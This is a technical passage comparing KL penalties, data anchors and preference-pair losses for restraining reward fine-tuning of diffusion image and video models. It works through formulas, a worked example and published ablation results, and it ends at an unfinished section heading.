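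During GRPO, the human-ranked images are no longer in the loss. The only explicit restraint is a KL penalty towards a reference model. The report does not specify which checkpoint this is, but the natural choice is the model as it stands after DPO. In that case the preference data still have an influence, and the closed form for KL-penalised training shows what kind. Write $p_0$ for the model before DPO, $s$ for the implicit reward that DPO learns, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ for the KL strengths of the two stages. The ideal final model is

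$$p^*(x\mid c) \propto p_0(x\mid c)\,\exp\left(\frac{s(x,c)}{\beta_1}+\frac{r(x,c)}{\beta_2}\right)$$

In theory, training in sequence is equivalent to maximising the sum of two rewards, one learned implicitly from the pairs and one explicit. However, $s$ extrapolates on unfamiliar images, as any reward model does, whereas a joint loss keeps training the model on images that people have judged.

Without a KL penalty, the difference is larger. In the one-weight example, joint training stops at a distance $m/(\lambda k)$ from the preferred value. Sequential training starts the reward stage at the preferred value and moves the weight away from it for as long as the stage lasts. A short final stage, like the Qwen team's, limits how far the weight can move.

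Qwen-Image's score on GenEval, a benchmark that checks objects, counts, colours and positions, rose from 0.87 to 0.91 over the two stages, DPO and then GRPO. The largest gain was in position, from 0.76 to 0.87. The team does not report a score between the stages, so the contribution of the human-ranked pairs is unknown. It also did not try combining the two stages into one.

### The same feedback through a reward model or through DPO

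One study used the same feedback in both ways, but in separate models. In *Doctor Approved*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 to turn a real photograph of one skin disease into an image of another on the same part of the body. They wanted the synthetic images to help train a diagnostic classifier.

A dermatologist wrote checklists covering the location, type, shape, colour and texture of lesions in each of 20 conditions. GPT-4o then marked every generated image against the relevant checklist, and the image in each pair that met more criteria became the winner. Because a model made the individual choices, the pairs are not human preference pairs in the usual sense.

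The reward method trained a network to predict whether an image met the criteria, then raised the likelihood of generated images in proportion to that prediction. Its loss also included a likelihood term on real photographs, which makes it a kind of joint loss, although the photographs were not ranked. The other method applied DPO to the pairs. The table shows how well a ResNet18 classifier trained on real and synthetic images performed on real test images, and how often medical experts judged that a generated image met at least three of the five criteria.

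| Training images for the classifier | Accuracy | F1 score | Generated images meeting at least three criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 29.31% | 28.73 | |
| Real plus synthetic, no feedback | 31.45% | 31.09 | 18.5% |
| Real plus synthetic, reward route | 33.49% | 30.40 | 38.9% |
| Real plus synthetic, DPO route | 38.33% | 37.01 | 55.5% |

DPO did better than the reward-model approach on every measure. The reward-model approach improved the images by the experts' count, but its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was slightly lower than with no feedback. Wang and colleagues suggest that DPO avoids the instability of training a reward model on few examples. This explanation is plausible because they settled on only 1,024 pairs.

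Another possible explanation is that DPO teaches the model what to avoid by pushing it away from the rejected image in each pair. Training on the reward does not do this, because the predicted reward is never negative, so the model copies good images strongly and bad ones weakly. If this explanation is right, a policy-gradient method with negative advantages might have closed part of the gap.

The quality of the feedback mattered as much as the training method. When Wang and colleagues replaced the detailed checklists with one-sentence descriptions, the accuracy of the DPO version fell from 38.33% to 32.83%, below that of the reward-based version with full checklists. A developer with a small budget for expert time may therefore gain more from improving the criteria than from changing the loss. Wang and colleagues never combined the two methods, so the study does not show whether doing so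 would beat DPO alone.

### Adding a pairwise loss to a reward

A brief search found no system that adds a pairwise loss on human-ranked images to a reward loss in the same update. Of the closest methods, *Pref-GRPO* (2025) uses pairwise preferences as the reward itself, inside GRPO. Liu and colleagues describe using a forward KL to anchor a model to stored data during reward training, but their method doesn't use rejected images.

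A developer who tries it can expect $\lambda$ to behave differently. The gradient of the Diffusion-DPO loss contains the multiplier $\sigma(-z)$, where $z$ is again the expression inside $\sigma$ in the loss. This multiplier is 0.5 at the start, when $z = 0$, but only 0.047 once $z$ reaches 3 for a pair the model has learned. The term has almost no effect on pairs that the model orders correctly by a wide margin. Its effect grows again if training on the reward shrinks the margin, but the multiplier can never exceed 1, twice its initial value. A $\lambda$ chosen from gradients at the first step may therefore be too small later.

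The gradient lengths should be measured again after a few hundred steps, separately for the pairwise loss and any anchor loss on the winners. Anchors still contribute gradient when $z$ is large and resist damage that affects winners and losers equally, so they may end up providing most of the restraint. Separate runs with the anchors alone and the pairwise loss alone would show whether they do. At the 8 GPU-hours per run that Xie and colleagues report, this comparison would take little compute on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

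## Preference data compared with a KL penalty

HyperAlign's ablation had no run with a KL penalty, so it doesn't show whether preference data or a KL penalty works better. One team has compared a KL penalty with a data anchor, which is an ordinary denoising loss on stored images or videos. The team used real videos and a model's own images, not images that people had ranked. The winner-only loss is also a data anchor, so the same mathematics applies to it, and some of the results may apply too.

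### The best model under each restraint

Suppose a model could set the probability of every possible image for a prompt separately. Write $p_i$ for the probability of image $i$, $r_i$ for its reward and $d_i$ for its share of the preferred images. Reward fine-tuning with a winner-only loss then maximises

$$\sum_i p_i r_i + \lambda\sum_i d_i\log p_i$$

The second sum is the average log-likelihood of the preferred images, which the denoising loss approximates. The probabilities must add up to one, so the model can make one image more likely only by making others less likely. A little extra probability on image $i$ raises the objective at the rate

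$$r_i + \frac{\lambda d_i}{p_i}$$

At the optimum this rate is the same for every image that the model produces. Otherwise, moving probability from an image with a low rate to one with a high rate would still raise the objective. Calling the common rate $\mu$ and solving for $p_i$ gives, for every image in the data,

$$p_i = \frac{\lambda d_i}{\mu - r_i}$$

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), a paper on language models, derives the same formula for a forward KL penalty, with the reference model's probabilities in place of $d_i$.

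A preferred image can never disappear from the output, because $\lambda d_i/p_i$ grows without limit as $p_i$ falls. An image outside the data has $d_i = 0$, so extra probability on it is worth only its reward. If that reward is below $\mu$, the optimal model never produces the image. If the reward is above $\mu$, the model moves probability onto the image, which makes the preferred images rarer and raises $\mu$ until $\mu$ equals the image's reward.

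With a KL penalty, by contrast, the optimum only reweights the reference model's own images by $\exp(r_i/\beta)$, so an image that the reference cannot produce keeps zero probability whatever its reward. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) expresses the contrast as a difference between reverse and forward KL. Any output outside the reference's range makes the reverse KL infinite, but adds only a finite amount to the forward KL. If half the output falls outside, that amount is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. In practice, the KL penalty's protection is not absolute either, because a diffusion model that samples with Gaussian noise gives nearly every image at least a tiny probability.

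### A worked example with one false reward

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the formulas. Images A and B each make up half of the preferred data. A has a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, and people agree that A is better. H is a broken image that no annotator saw, and the reward model wrongly gives it a reward of 3.

With $\lambda = 1$, H enters the output and $\mu$ rises to 3. A then gets $0.5/(3-1)$, or 25%, B gets $0.5/3$, or 17%, and H gets the remaining 58%. With $\lambda = 3$, the same calculation would give A and B a combined 125%, which is impossible, so $\mu$ is higher, at 3.58, and H gets nothing. For the KL penalty, the result also depends on how often the reference model produces H. The table assumes that A and B share the rest of the reference model's output equally.

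| Restraint | A | B | H | H if its false reward were 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Preferred images, $\lambda = 1$ | 25% | 17% | 58% | 89% |
| Preferred images, $\lambda = 2.4$ | 60% | 40% | 0% | 75% |
| Preferred images, $\lambda = 3$ | 58% | 42% | 0% | 68% |
| KL, $\beta = 1$, reference gives H 0.001 | 72% | 27% | 1.1% | 92% |
| KL, $\beta = 1$, reference gives H 0.1 | 33% | 12% | 55% | 99.9% |
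| KL, $\beta = 2.5$, reference gives H 0.001 | 60% | 40% | 0.3% | 4% |
| KL, $\beta = 2.5$, reference gives H 0.1 | 46% | 31% | 23% | 83% |

Without a restraint, the diffusion model produces only H. With a better reward model, it would produce only A instead. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in general, the distribution with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the image with the highest score. Even a perfect reward therefore needs some restraint if users want variety.

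The weights $\lambda$ and $\beta$ have different units, so setting them to equal values does not make the two restraints equally strong. A fairer match is $\lambda = 2.4$ with $\beta = 2.5$, since both make A about one and a half times as common as B. At those strengths, the two restraints give almost the same result when the reference rarely produces H. When the reference produces H 10% of the time, the KL penalty lets it rise to 23%, and no value of $\beta$ can bring it below 10%, because the penalty only pulls the model back towards the reference. The preferred images still remove H, so they can correct a fault that the reference already has.

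The result reverses when the false reward is very large. With a reward of 10, H makes up 75% of the output under the data anchor, but only 4% under a matched KL penalty whose reference model rarely produces it. The KL penalty strongly discourages images that are rare under the reference, while the data anchor discourages them only because they take probability from the preferred images. The better restraint depends on how often the original model produced the flaw that the reward model scores highest, and on how much the reward model overrates it.

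A real network cannot set each probability separately. Training on A and B changes weights that also affect H, which might make H more or less likely. The calculation also assumes training to the optimum, but developers usually stop well before it.

### The case against the KL penalty

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) make the strongest criticism of KL penalties in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*. They argue that the penalty is weak because training computes it on the fine-tuned model's own samples. As the reward pushes the model towards unusual images, its partly denoised images become unlike anything the reference model was trained on. The reference model's predictions for these images are unreliable, so the distance from them is a poor measure of damage. Sampling takes many steps, so small deviations at each step can also add up to a large shift.

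The penalty still measures divergence from the reference correctly, apart from sampling noise, but the reference itself may give strange images far too much probability, as in the rows of the table where it gives H 0.1. The fine-tuned model starts as a copy of the reference, so the two networks probably share many mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, and shared mistakes add nothing to the penalty.

Ye and colleagues tested the argument on a version of Cosmos2.5, NVIDIA's video generation model. They used Flow-GRPO, the KL-penalised method that Liu, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Flow-GRPO* (2025), and set the penalty at $\beta = 0.1$, ten times the value in their main comparison. The measured divergence levelled off around the middle of training, but unrealistic noise textures still appeared in later videos.

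This run shows that a stable KL does not guarantee good output, but it does not establish why. In the worked example, the model that produces H 55% of the time is also at a stable optimum, with a KL divergence of only about 0.67. A large enough false reward would outweigh the penalty even if the reference were accurate. Computing the penalty separately on the noisy videos and on clean ones would help to distinguish this explanation from an unreliable reference, which should penalise the noisy ones too little.

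### A theorem for a different loss

Ye and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a denoising loss on data, in a method called DDRL (Data-regularized Diffusion Reinforcement Learning). In theory, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\left[g\left(\frac{r(x,c)-Z}{\beta}\right)\right] - L_{\text{data}}(\theta), \qquad g(u) = -e^{-u}$$

Here $L_{\text{data}}$ is the denoising loss, weighted so that it equals the forward KL up to a constant. $Z$ is a kind of average reward over the data, $\beta\log\mathbb{E}[\exp(r/\beta)]$. The function $g$ makes every reward negative without changing how the images rank.

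The squeezing is what makes the theorem work. Writing $u_i$ for $(r_i - Z)/\beta$ and repeating the earlier derivation with $g(u_i)$ as the reward gives

$$p_i = \frac{d_i}{\mu - g(u_i)} = \frac{d_i}{\mu + e^{-u_i}}$$

The definition of $Z$ makes these probabilities add up to one when $\mu = 0$, so $p_i = d_i\,e^{(r_i-Z)/\beta}$. This is the KL optimum with the data in place of the reference model. An image outside the data now gets zero probability, however high its reward, because its transformed reward is always below $\mu = 0$. In the worked example with $\beta = 1$, A would get 73%, B 27% and H 0%, even if H had a false reward of 10.

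However, Ye and colleagues left $g$ out of the version they trained, to keep the rewards on the same scale as in the competing methods, and used GRPO's group-relative advantages instead. Without $g$, the optimum for a fixed reward has the form $\lambda d_i/(\mu - r_i)$, and an image outside the data can have nonzero probability if its reward is high enough. This formula is only approximate for DDRL, because an image's advantage depends on the other images in its group and so changes during training. The theorem therefore does not explain the experimental results, and a developer who wants its guarantee would have to restore $g$ and test it.

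### The video votes

For the main comparison, Ye and colleagues trained Cosmos2.5 at two sizes, 2 and 14 billion parameters, against two rewards. One was VideoAlign, a model that scores visual quality, motion and match to the prompt. The other was the average of five automatic measures from the VBench benchmark. People judged videos made from text alone and videos made from a starting image, which gives eight settings. For the denoising loss, the researchers used at most 8,000 of the high-quality videos on which the model had already been fine-tuned.

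The table gives the results for the smaller model, trained on VideoAlign and generating from text. The last column is the percentage of votes for the method minus the percentage for DDRL.

| Method | Match to prompt | Motion quality | Visual quality | Average reward | Vote margin against DDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.69 | −0.45 | −0.01 | 0.408 | −22.9 |
| DanceGRPO, no KL | 1.50 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.715 | −10.5 |
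| Flow-GRPO, KL with $\beta = 0.01$ | 1.67 | −0.43 | −0.02 | 0.408 | −6.7 |
| DDRL | 1.76 | −0.19 | 0.24 | 0.604 | |

DanceGRPO reached the highest average reward by raising two of the scores while its score for matching the prompt fell. DDRL improved all three. Voters favoured DDRL over Flow-GRPO in all eight settings, by 4.2 to 13.0 points.

The study collected about 9,600 votes, or 400 for each of the 24 comparisons if they were spread evenly. The margin of error for each comparison is then up to 10 points, so most individual differences could be chance. The average lead over Flow-GRPO is 8.1 points, with a margin of at most about 3.5 if the votes are independent. The overall preference is therefore fairly secure, provided the voters were impartial. Half of the fifteen voters had co-written the paper. They did not know which method had made which video, but someone familiar with each method's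 typical faults might guess.

The methods ended at different rewards, which is a bigger problem for the comparison. On the smaller model, Flow-GRPO did not raise the VideoAlign reward when generating from text. It may have lost there because the KL penalty prevented useful learning, rather than because the penalty failed to prevent damage. The runs also differed in their sampling settings, as Flow-GRPO trained with 10 steps and guidance, while DDRL trained with 20 steps and no guidance.

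There is some evidence that longer training damaged the models trained with DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. After 256 iterations, twice as many as in the main comparison, people preferred the original model's videos to those of either method. Ye and colleagues report the same result for Flow-GRPO at $\beta$ values from 0.001 to 0.1. People still preferred DDRL's videos to the original model's, and DDRL's reward had risen further, from 0.604 to 0.627. On this video model, at least, the data anchor allowed longer training than the KL penalty did.

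### A test without any new data

The image experiment is more informative because it removes the advantage of extra data. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write legible text in images. The OCR reward used a text reader to check how closely the written characters matched the prompt. The images in DDRL's denoising loss came from the original model, and many contained misspelled text. The team compared checkpoints with similar OCR rewards.

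| Method | OCR reward | CLIP | PickScore | ImageReward | Vote margin against DDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.566 | 0.321 | 0.865 | 1.13 | |
| DanceGRPO, no KL | 0.846 | 0.309 | 0.837 | 0.80 | −53.0 |
| Flow-GRPO, with KL | 0.845 | 0.313 | 0.855 | 1.03 | −22.1 |
| DDRL | 0.823 | 0.320 | 0.865 | 1.14 | |

DDRL achieved 92% of Flow-GRPO's gain in OCR reward, and voters preferred its images by 22.1 points. The competing methods tended to simplify the picture and put large lettering in the middle, which makes the text easier to read. DDRL kept more of the original model's detail and realism.

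The KL penalty compared the fine-tuned model with the original on new samples, while the denoising loss used samples that the original had generated beforehand. The difference in votes therefore suggests that anchoring to fixed images can work better than a KL penalty, even if those images add no information beyond what is in the original model. So a winner-only loss could beat a KL penalty even if the human choices contributed nothing.

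The gap in reward weakens the result slightly, because a Flow-GRPO checkpoint stopped at a reward of 0.823 might have looked better. The two methods also used different learning rates, since Ye and colleagues lowered DDRL's from 0.0003 to 0.0001 for stability.

### Evidence that KL penalties work

Flow-GRPO's own ablation is much more favourable to the KL penalty. Liu, Liu and colleagues trained the same image model with and without it on three tasks, using GenEval score, text accuracy and PickScore as the rewards. They measured side effects on DrawBench, a separate set of varied prompts, with several scores including DeQA, which estimates technical image quality.

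| Training | Score on the trained task | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 (GenEval), 0.59 (text), 21.72 (PickScore) | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval, no KL | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval, with KL | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text, no KL | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text, with KL | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore, no KL | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore, with KL | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

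On the first two tasks, the KL penalty prevented a large loss of quality and reduced the final reward only slightly. With PickScore, training without the penalty did not hurt the quality scores, but it made the images for each prompt converge on one style, and different seeds gave nearly identical pictures.

The comparisons are stronger than most because they are made at nearly equal reward. They support Liu, Liu and colleagues' claim that a KL penalty is not just a form of early stopping, because stopping the unpenalised runs sooner would have lowered their task scores. The main weakness is that all the evidence is automatic scores and sample images. The team reports that KL training took longer and that occasional reward hacking remained on some prompts.

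The same method looks much worse in the DDRL paper. On the text task, ImageReward rose from 0.87 to 0.95 with Liu, Liu and colleagues' KL penalty, but fell from 1.13 to 1.03 in Ye and colleagues' run. Differences in tuning could explain this, since developers usually put more effort into their own method. The test prompts may matter too. DrawBench covers general subjects, while Ye and colleagues followed Flow-GRPO's text-rendering set-up, where the simplified pictures appear. A KL penalty could preserve general ability and still allow shortcuts on the trained task.

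Two newer papers broadly agree with the Flow-GRPO ablation:

- *dFlowGRPO* (2026), on a different family of image generators, reached a GenEval score of 0.93 with and without a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.01$. The penalty clearly improved most of the other scores on DrawBench.
- *Flow-DPPO* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model from the FLUX.2 family on several rewards at once. A penalty of $\beta = 0.001$ reduced early hacking of the auxiliary rewards, such as PickScore and HPSv2, and raised the final score on GenEval2.

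Together these results outweigh the finding in *Explicit Critic Guidance*, described earlier, that the KL penalty mostly slowed training. But that paper also compared models at equal reward, so the disagreement is real and probably depends on the reward and the training method.

The often-cited animal experiment in *PRDP* cannot show how much of the improvement came from the KL penalty, because the runs with and without it used different algorithms. The run without KL used DDPO, a policy-gradient method, and the run with KL used PRDP, which trains the model to predict the difference in reward between two of its own images. The KL penalty is built into that prediction target, so it cannot simply be turned off. PRDP also limits how far each update can move the model, and without this limit its output soon turned to noise. The two algorithms differ greatly in stability. In a separate test on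 more than 100,000 prompts, DDPO's HPSv2 score fell below the original model's, while PRDP's rose.

### What a KL penalty costs

The main drawback of the KL penalty is slower learning. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared methods after the same number of training steps, again on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. After 600 steps on text rendering, the OCR score was 0.92 without KL and 0.86 with $\beta = 0.01$. After 2,000 steps on GenEval, the score was 0.94 without KL and 0.81 with it. The penalised models stayed at or above the original model's level on all the quality scores they weren't trained on. Liu, Liu and colleagues' results suggest that longer training can recover much of the missing reward.

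GARDO reduces this drawback by applying the KL penalty to only about 10% of the images in each batch. It ranks every image by the trained reward and by two other scorers, an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, and penalises those that rank much higher on the trained reward than on the others. If an image beats 95% of its batch on OCR but only 20% on average under the other scorers, the gap of 75 points suggests that its reward is misleading.

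The method also occasionally replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model and gives more credit to good images that differ from the rest of their group. With all three changes, the OCR score was 0.92 after 600 steps and the GenEval score was 0.95 after 2,000.

The aesthetic predictor and ImageReward help determine which images GARDO penalises, so they are not independent checks on its results. HPSv3 had no such role. On the GenEval task, the HPSv3 score was 9.70 for the original model, 6.91 after training without a penalty, 9.27 with GARDO and 10.17 with the ordinary KL penalty. GARDO therefore prevented most of the drop. The ordinary penalty prevented all of it, but the model learned less.

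A KL penalty can also keep a model from learning abilities that the original model lacks. He et al. trained a model on pictures of one to nine objects and then asked it for ten. The original model produced the right number 1% of the time. After training, accuracy was 9% with $\beta = 0.04$, 27% with $\beta = 0.01$, 28% without a KL penalty and 38% with GARDO. The original model rarely produced images with exactly ten objects, so a strong penalty discouraged them much as it would discourage a rare flaw.

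This may be an advantage of a data anchor. In the worked example, H could equally be a correct picture of ten objects that nobody had ranked. With the preferred images as the anchor, the model would start producing H once its reward was high enough, whereas a strong KL penalty would keep H rare. But neither restraint separates useful new abilities from new ways to exploit the reward, so a data anchor that allows more of the first also allows more of the second.

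The best weight for the KL penalty is also hard to predict. Jena and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL with DRaFT and a KL penalty at eight weights. SDXL gave its best images at a weight of 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1. Each run took 32 H100 GPU-hours, so testing all eight weights took 256 GPU-hours for each combination of model and reward. A data anchor also has a weight to tune, and no comparable study shows that its best value transfers better between models.

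Jena and colleagues attribute part of the problem to applying the KL penalty at every sampling step, although variety depends mostly on the early steps. Their alternative follows the original model's predictions at the start of sampling and gradually switches to the fine-tuned model's. It balanced reward and variety better than KL on their automatic measures, but their user study of 36 people compared it only with unregularised DRaFT. The KL runs were also at a disadvantage because gradients passed through only the last sampling step, so the penalty could do little to preserve what earlier steps had determined.

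### An earlier comparison in language models

Developers of language models faced the same choice. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) made InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 on a learned reward with a KL penalty. The model became more helpful but got worse at some standard language tests. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates reversed the declines on two reading-comprehension tests with little reduction in reward. Raising the KL coefficient instead lowered the reward substantially and never fully recovered the test scores.

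This is an early example of a data anchor working better than a stronger KL penalty. The anchor was used alongside the usual penalty, and its text was unranked. The benefit appeared on skills that the pretraining text plausibly exercises. Human-preferred images might not protect an image model as broadly, because they are far fewer than pretraining images and cover a narrower range of subjects.

### The missing experiment

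The DDRL results make a reasonable case that a data anchor can restrain reward fine-tuning better than a KL penalty, although they come from one team. They provide no evidence about human choices, and HyperAlign lacks the control runs that could supply it. To find out whether human preference data restrain a model better than KL, and why, an experiment would need at least these runs, all with the same original model, reward, prompts and optimiser:

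| Added to the reward loss | What the run would show |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How much early stopping alone achieves |
| KL penalty | The standard restraint |
| Denoising loss on the original model's own images | Compared with KL, the effect of anchoring to fixed images |
| Denoising loss on the losers of human-ranked pairs | Compared with the model's own images, the effect of images from other sources |
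| Denoising loss on the winners of the same pairs | Compared with the losers, the effect of the human choice |
| KL penalty and denoising loss on winners | Whether the two restraints work better together |

The most important comparison is between regularising with winners and regularising with losers, because both sets come from the same generators and prompts. If the two runs gave equally good images at the same reward, annotation would add nothing to the regularisation, and a developer could use cheaper unranked images. The losers should go through the ordinary denoising loss, to show what the human choice adds. A later run could then test a pairwise loss.

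Each restraint needs to be tested at several strengths, or a badly tuned weight could decide the result. The fairest procedure is to save checkpoints throughout every run and have people compare images from checkpoints with the same reward. Testing five restraints at four strengths each, plus one run without a restraint, takes 21 runs, or 63 with three random seeds. Xie and colleagues report 8 GPU-hours for a HyperAlign run on Stable Diffusion 1.5. At that rate, training would take about 500 GPU-hours. Each comparison would need roughly 800 votes to reliably detect a preference of 55% to 45%.

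The worked example also suggests using two rewards. One would encourage a fault that the original model often shows but the preferred images show less, such as over-saturated colour. Preference data should do better there, because a KL penalty cannot reduce a fault below its original level. The other reward would strongly encourage something the original model almost never produces, such as a dense artificial texture. In that case the KL penalty should do better, unless training on the preferred images also makes the texture less likely through shared weights.

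## Where the pairs stop constraining the model

Training on preferred images can suppress a texture that nobody ranked only if the training's effect spreads beyond the ranked images. Some spread is certain, because one set of weights produces every image, but the effect probably weakens as the model's output becomes less like the data. Few studies have measured this directly in image models, so the evidence is mainly arithmetic on the noising formula and research on language models.

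### How far one ranked image reaches

During preference training, the network receives noised copies of the ranked images, and the preference term supplies a gradient only at those inputs. Take a winner and some other image at a distance $D$ from it in the compressed representation. Adding noise turns each image into a cloud of possible inputs. The centres of the clouds are $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,D$ apart, and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}$ in every direction. Measured in standard deviations, the separation is

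$$s = \frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,D}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}}$$

With $D = 10$, the separation is about 1 at $\bar\alpha = 0.01$, and an ideal observer guessing the source of one noised copy would be wrong 31% of the time. At $\bar\alpha = 0.5$ the separation is 10, and the observer would be wrong about once in 3.5 million guesses.

A gradient from the noised winner also acts on inputs that the other image could have produced if the two images' noised distributions overlap, but otherwise the preference term almost never includes those inputs.

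| Distance between the images | Separation at $\bar\alpha = 0.01$ | At $\bar\alpha = 0.5$ | At $\bar\alpha = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 181 | 18 | 181 | 1,800 |

A distance of 10 is small for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which represents an image as 16,384 numbers with a typical size of about 1. Two images 10 apart differ by about 0.08 per number, while two unrelated images would be about 181 apart if the numbers were independent. On the schedule that Ho and colleagues used, the clouds of two unrelated images overlap only around the last noising step, where the separation is 1.1.

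Direct overlap therefore extends little further than near-copies of the ranked images, and any wider effect has to come from the shared weights. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the model's error on a winner, and $g_y$ the gradient of its error on some other image $y$. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the winner changes the error on $y$ by about

$$\Delta e_y \approx -\eta\, g_y^\top g_w$$

If the gradients point in similar directions, the model also gets better at denoising $y$. If they are perpendicular, its error on $y$ doesn't change. A developer would want the error to fall for a good unranked image and rise for an image that exploits the reward, but the winner-only loss controls neither.

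### Why fine texture is a weak spot

The short reach at low noise matters because the later denoising steps mostly determine texture. *MixGRPO* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) bases its reward training on this difference between early and late steps. It adds random noise to the sampling only within a short window of steps, and moves this window from high noise to low noise as training proceeds. The sampled images vary widely at first and much less by the end of training.

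Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to images with fine grain, and adding grain moves an otherwise acceptable image by $D = 10$. At $\bar\alpha = 0.01$, noise largely hides the grain, so a gradient from the grain-free image also affects the model's output for the grainy version. This gradient can help preserve the layout but provides little information about grain. At $\bar\alpha = 0.5$, the grainy inputs are 10 standard deviations from the grain-free ones. Reward training can then make the model continue grain once it has appeared, without necessarily raising the error on any winner.

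At noise levels where noised winners and noised grainy images partly overlap, a winner-only term can still discourage the model from starting to add grain. But this requires a winner that resembles the generated image in everything except the grain, and most generated images have no such match. Giving the term more weight at low noise strengthens its effect on inputs without grain but does not extend it to grainy ones.

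This account is an inference from the formula, and shared weights could protect the model better than it suggests. If it is right, the problem should be worst for methods such as DRaFT with $K=1$, whose reward gradient comes entirely from the last sampling step. More encouragingly, *MixGRPO* reports that training only the earliest steps remained competitive. A developer could therefore get much of the reward from the steps where ranked images constrain the model most broadly.

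When the noisy versions of a winner and its loser overlap widely, the same noisy input can come from either, so their labels partly cancel in a pairwise loss. *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the quality of a half-finished image as the average reward of all the finished images it could become. It shows examples in which the half-finished version of the eventual loser scores higher than the winner's, by an aesthetic predictor or by ImageReward. The paper analyses D3PO, a form of DPO that trains on the model's own sampling paths. Diffusion-DPO adds noise to finished images instead, but a heavily noised winner could also turn into a poor image.

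### Prompts that nobody ranked

Long instructions, exact counts and rendered text are the obvious cases. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, a paper on language models, prove a guarantee for new prompts that depends on how common each kind of prompt was in training. The bound on lost quality grows in proportion to

$$C = \max_c \frac{\text{share of prompt } c \text{ in use}}{\text{share of prompt } c \text{ in training}}$$

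and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. Suppose one prompt for rendered text makes up 20% of the prompts in use but 0.1% of those in preference training. The ratio is 200, so keeping the same bound would take 40,000 times as many pairs. If the prompt never occurred in training, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee disappears. Real networks generalise between similar prompts, so these figures describe the guarantee and not the likely damage.

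The data anchor in Ye and colleagues' text-rendering experiment may have worked partly because its images were the original model's own attempts at the task, and so covered the task well. A public preference set would probably cover the task much less well, so the same loss might protect the model less.

Missing prompts are the easiest gap to find, because a developer can compare the ranked prompts with the reward prompts before training. Liu, Lu and colleagues converted prompts into vectors of 1,536 numbers and plotted the two directions of greatest variation. The test prompts lay roughly within the area the training prompts covered, but a plot of only two directions can easily hide a missing type of prompt. A safer check is to find the nearest ranked prompt for each reward prompt and read the hundred worst matches.

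### Images from older generators

A dataset can cover every prompt and still contain only winners that are worse than a strong model's own images. The preference term then supplies no direct gradient at the model's images and pulls the model back towards worse ones, as winner-only training on Pick-a-Pic probably did to SDXL. A pairwise loss is less affected because it uses the difference between the two images, but that difference may no longer be useful. For example, choices between a hand with six fingers and one with seven give little information about the faults of a model that draws hands correctly.

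Dropping the reference model, as MaPO does, makes an unfamiliar style easier to learn but adds no information about what the current model makes.

### Faults that no annotator saw

Reward training can produce faults that never appeared in the ranked images, or make a rare feature appear in every image. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that training with DiffusionNFT, another reward fine-tuning method, produced white backgrounds. Annotators have surely seen white backgrounds and may have liked them in product photographs, but the model uses them far too often. Each vote compares only two images, so it cannot directly record that a hundred images look too similar.

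Reward models are also less reliable on unfamiliar output. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured this in a language model. They called a response unsupported if it contained at least one token that their model of the reward-training data ruled out at that position. The reward model ranked 75.91% of pairs of supported responses correctly, but only 58.10% of pairs of unsupported ones. The share of unsupported responses grew during training. They treated a stronger reward model's rankings as correct, so the percentages measure agreement with that model, not with people.

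The same thing probably happens with images, since HPS was barely better than chance on visibly defective pictures. It would be especially harmful when the reward model and the preference term use the same votes. Both then lack evidence about the same kinds of image, and the reward's errors grow just where the preference term stops counteracting them. A separate set of pairs helps only if it contains different kinds of image.

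Dai and colleagues also object that a KL penalty doesn't account for where the reward model is reliable. It penalises a large move towards familiar, well-judged responses as much as an equally large move towards unfamiliar ones. Their own method penalises only unsupported responses, but it checks text one token at a time, and a diffusion model has no equivalent list of permitted next steps.

### People whose taste is missing

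A dataset may also leave out groups of people. Suppose 95% of voters choose a crisp drawing over a soft watercolour 80% of the time, and the other 5% choose the watercolour 90% of the time. The crisp drawing then wins 76.5% of all votes. At the minimum of the Diffusion-DPO loss, the expression inside $\sigma$ is 1.18, compared with 1.39 if the smaller group had not voted, so the group's consistent taste has almost the same effect as a few careless votes.

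The winner-only loss preserves the minority's taste better, because watercolours make up 23.5% of the winners and the model must keep producing them to keep the loss low. Neither loss can preserve the taste of people who never voted. If their favourite kind of image appears only as a loser, a pairwise loss trains the model away from it. This case is an illustration, and the size of the effect in existing image datasets is unknown.

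### Why a pairwise loss leaves other images free

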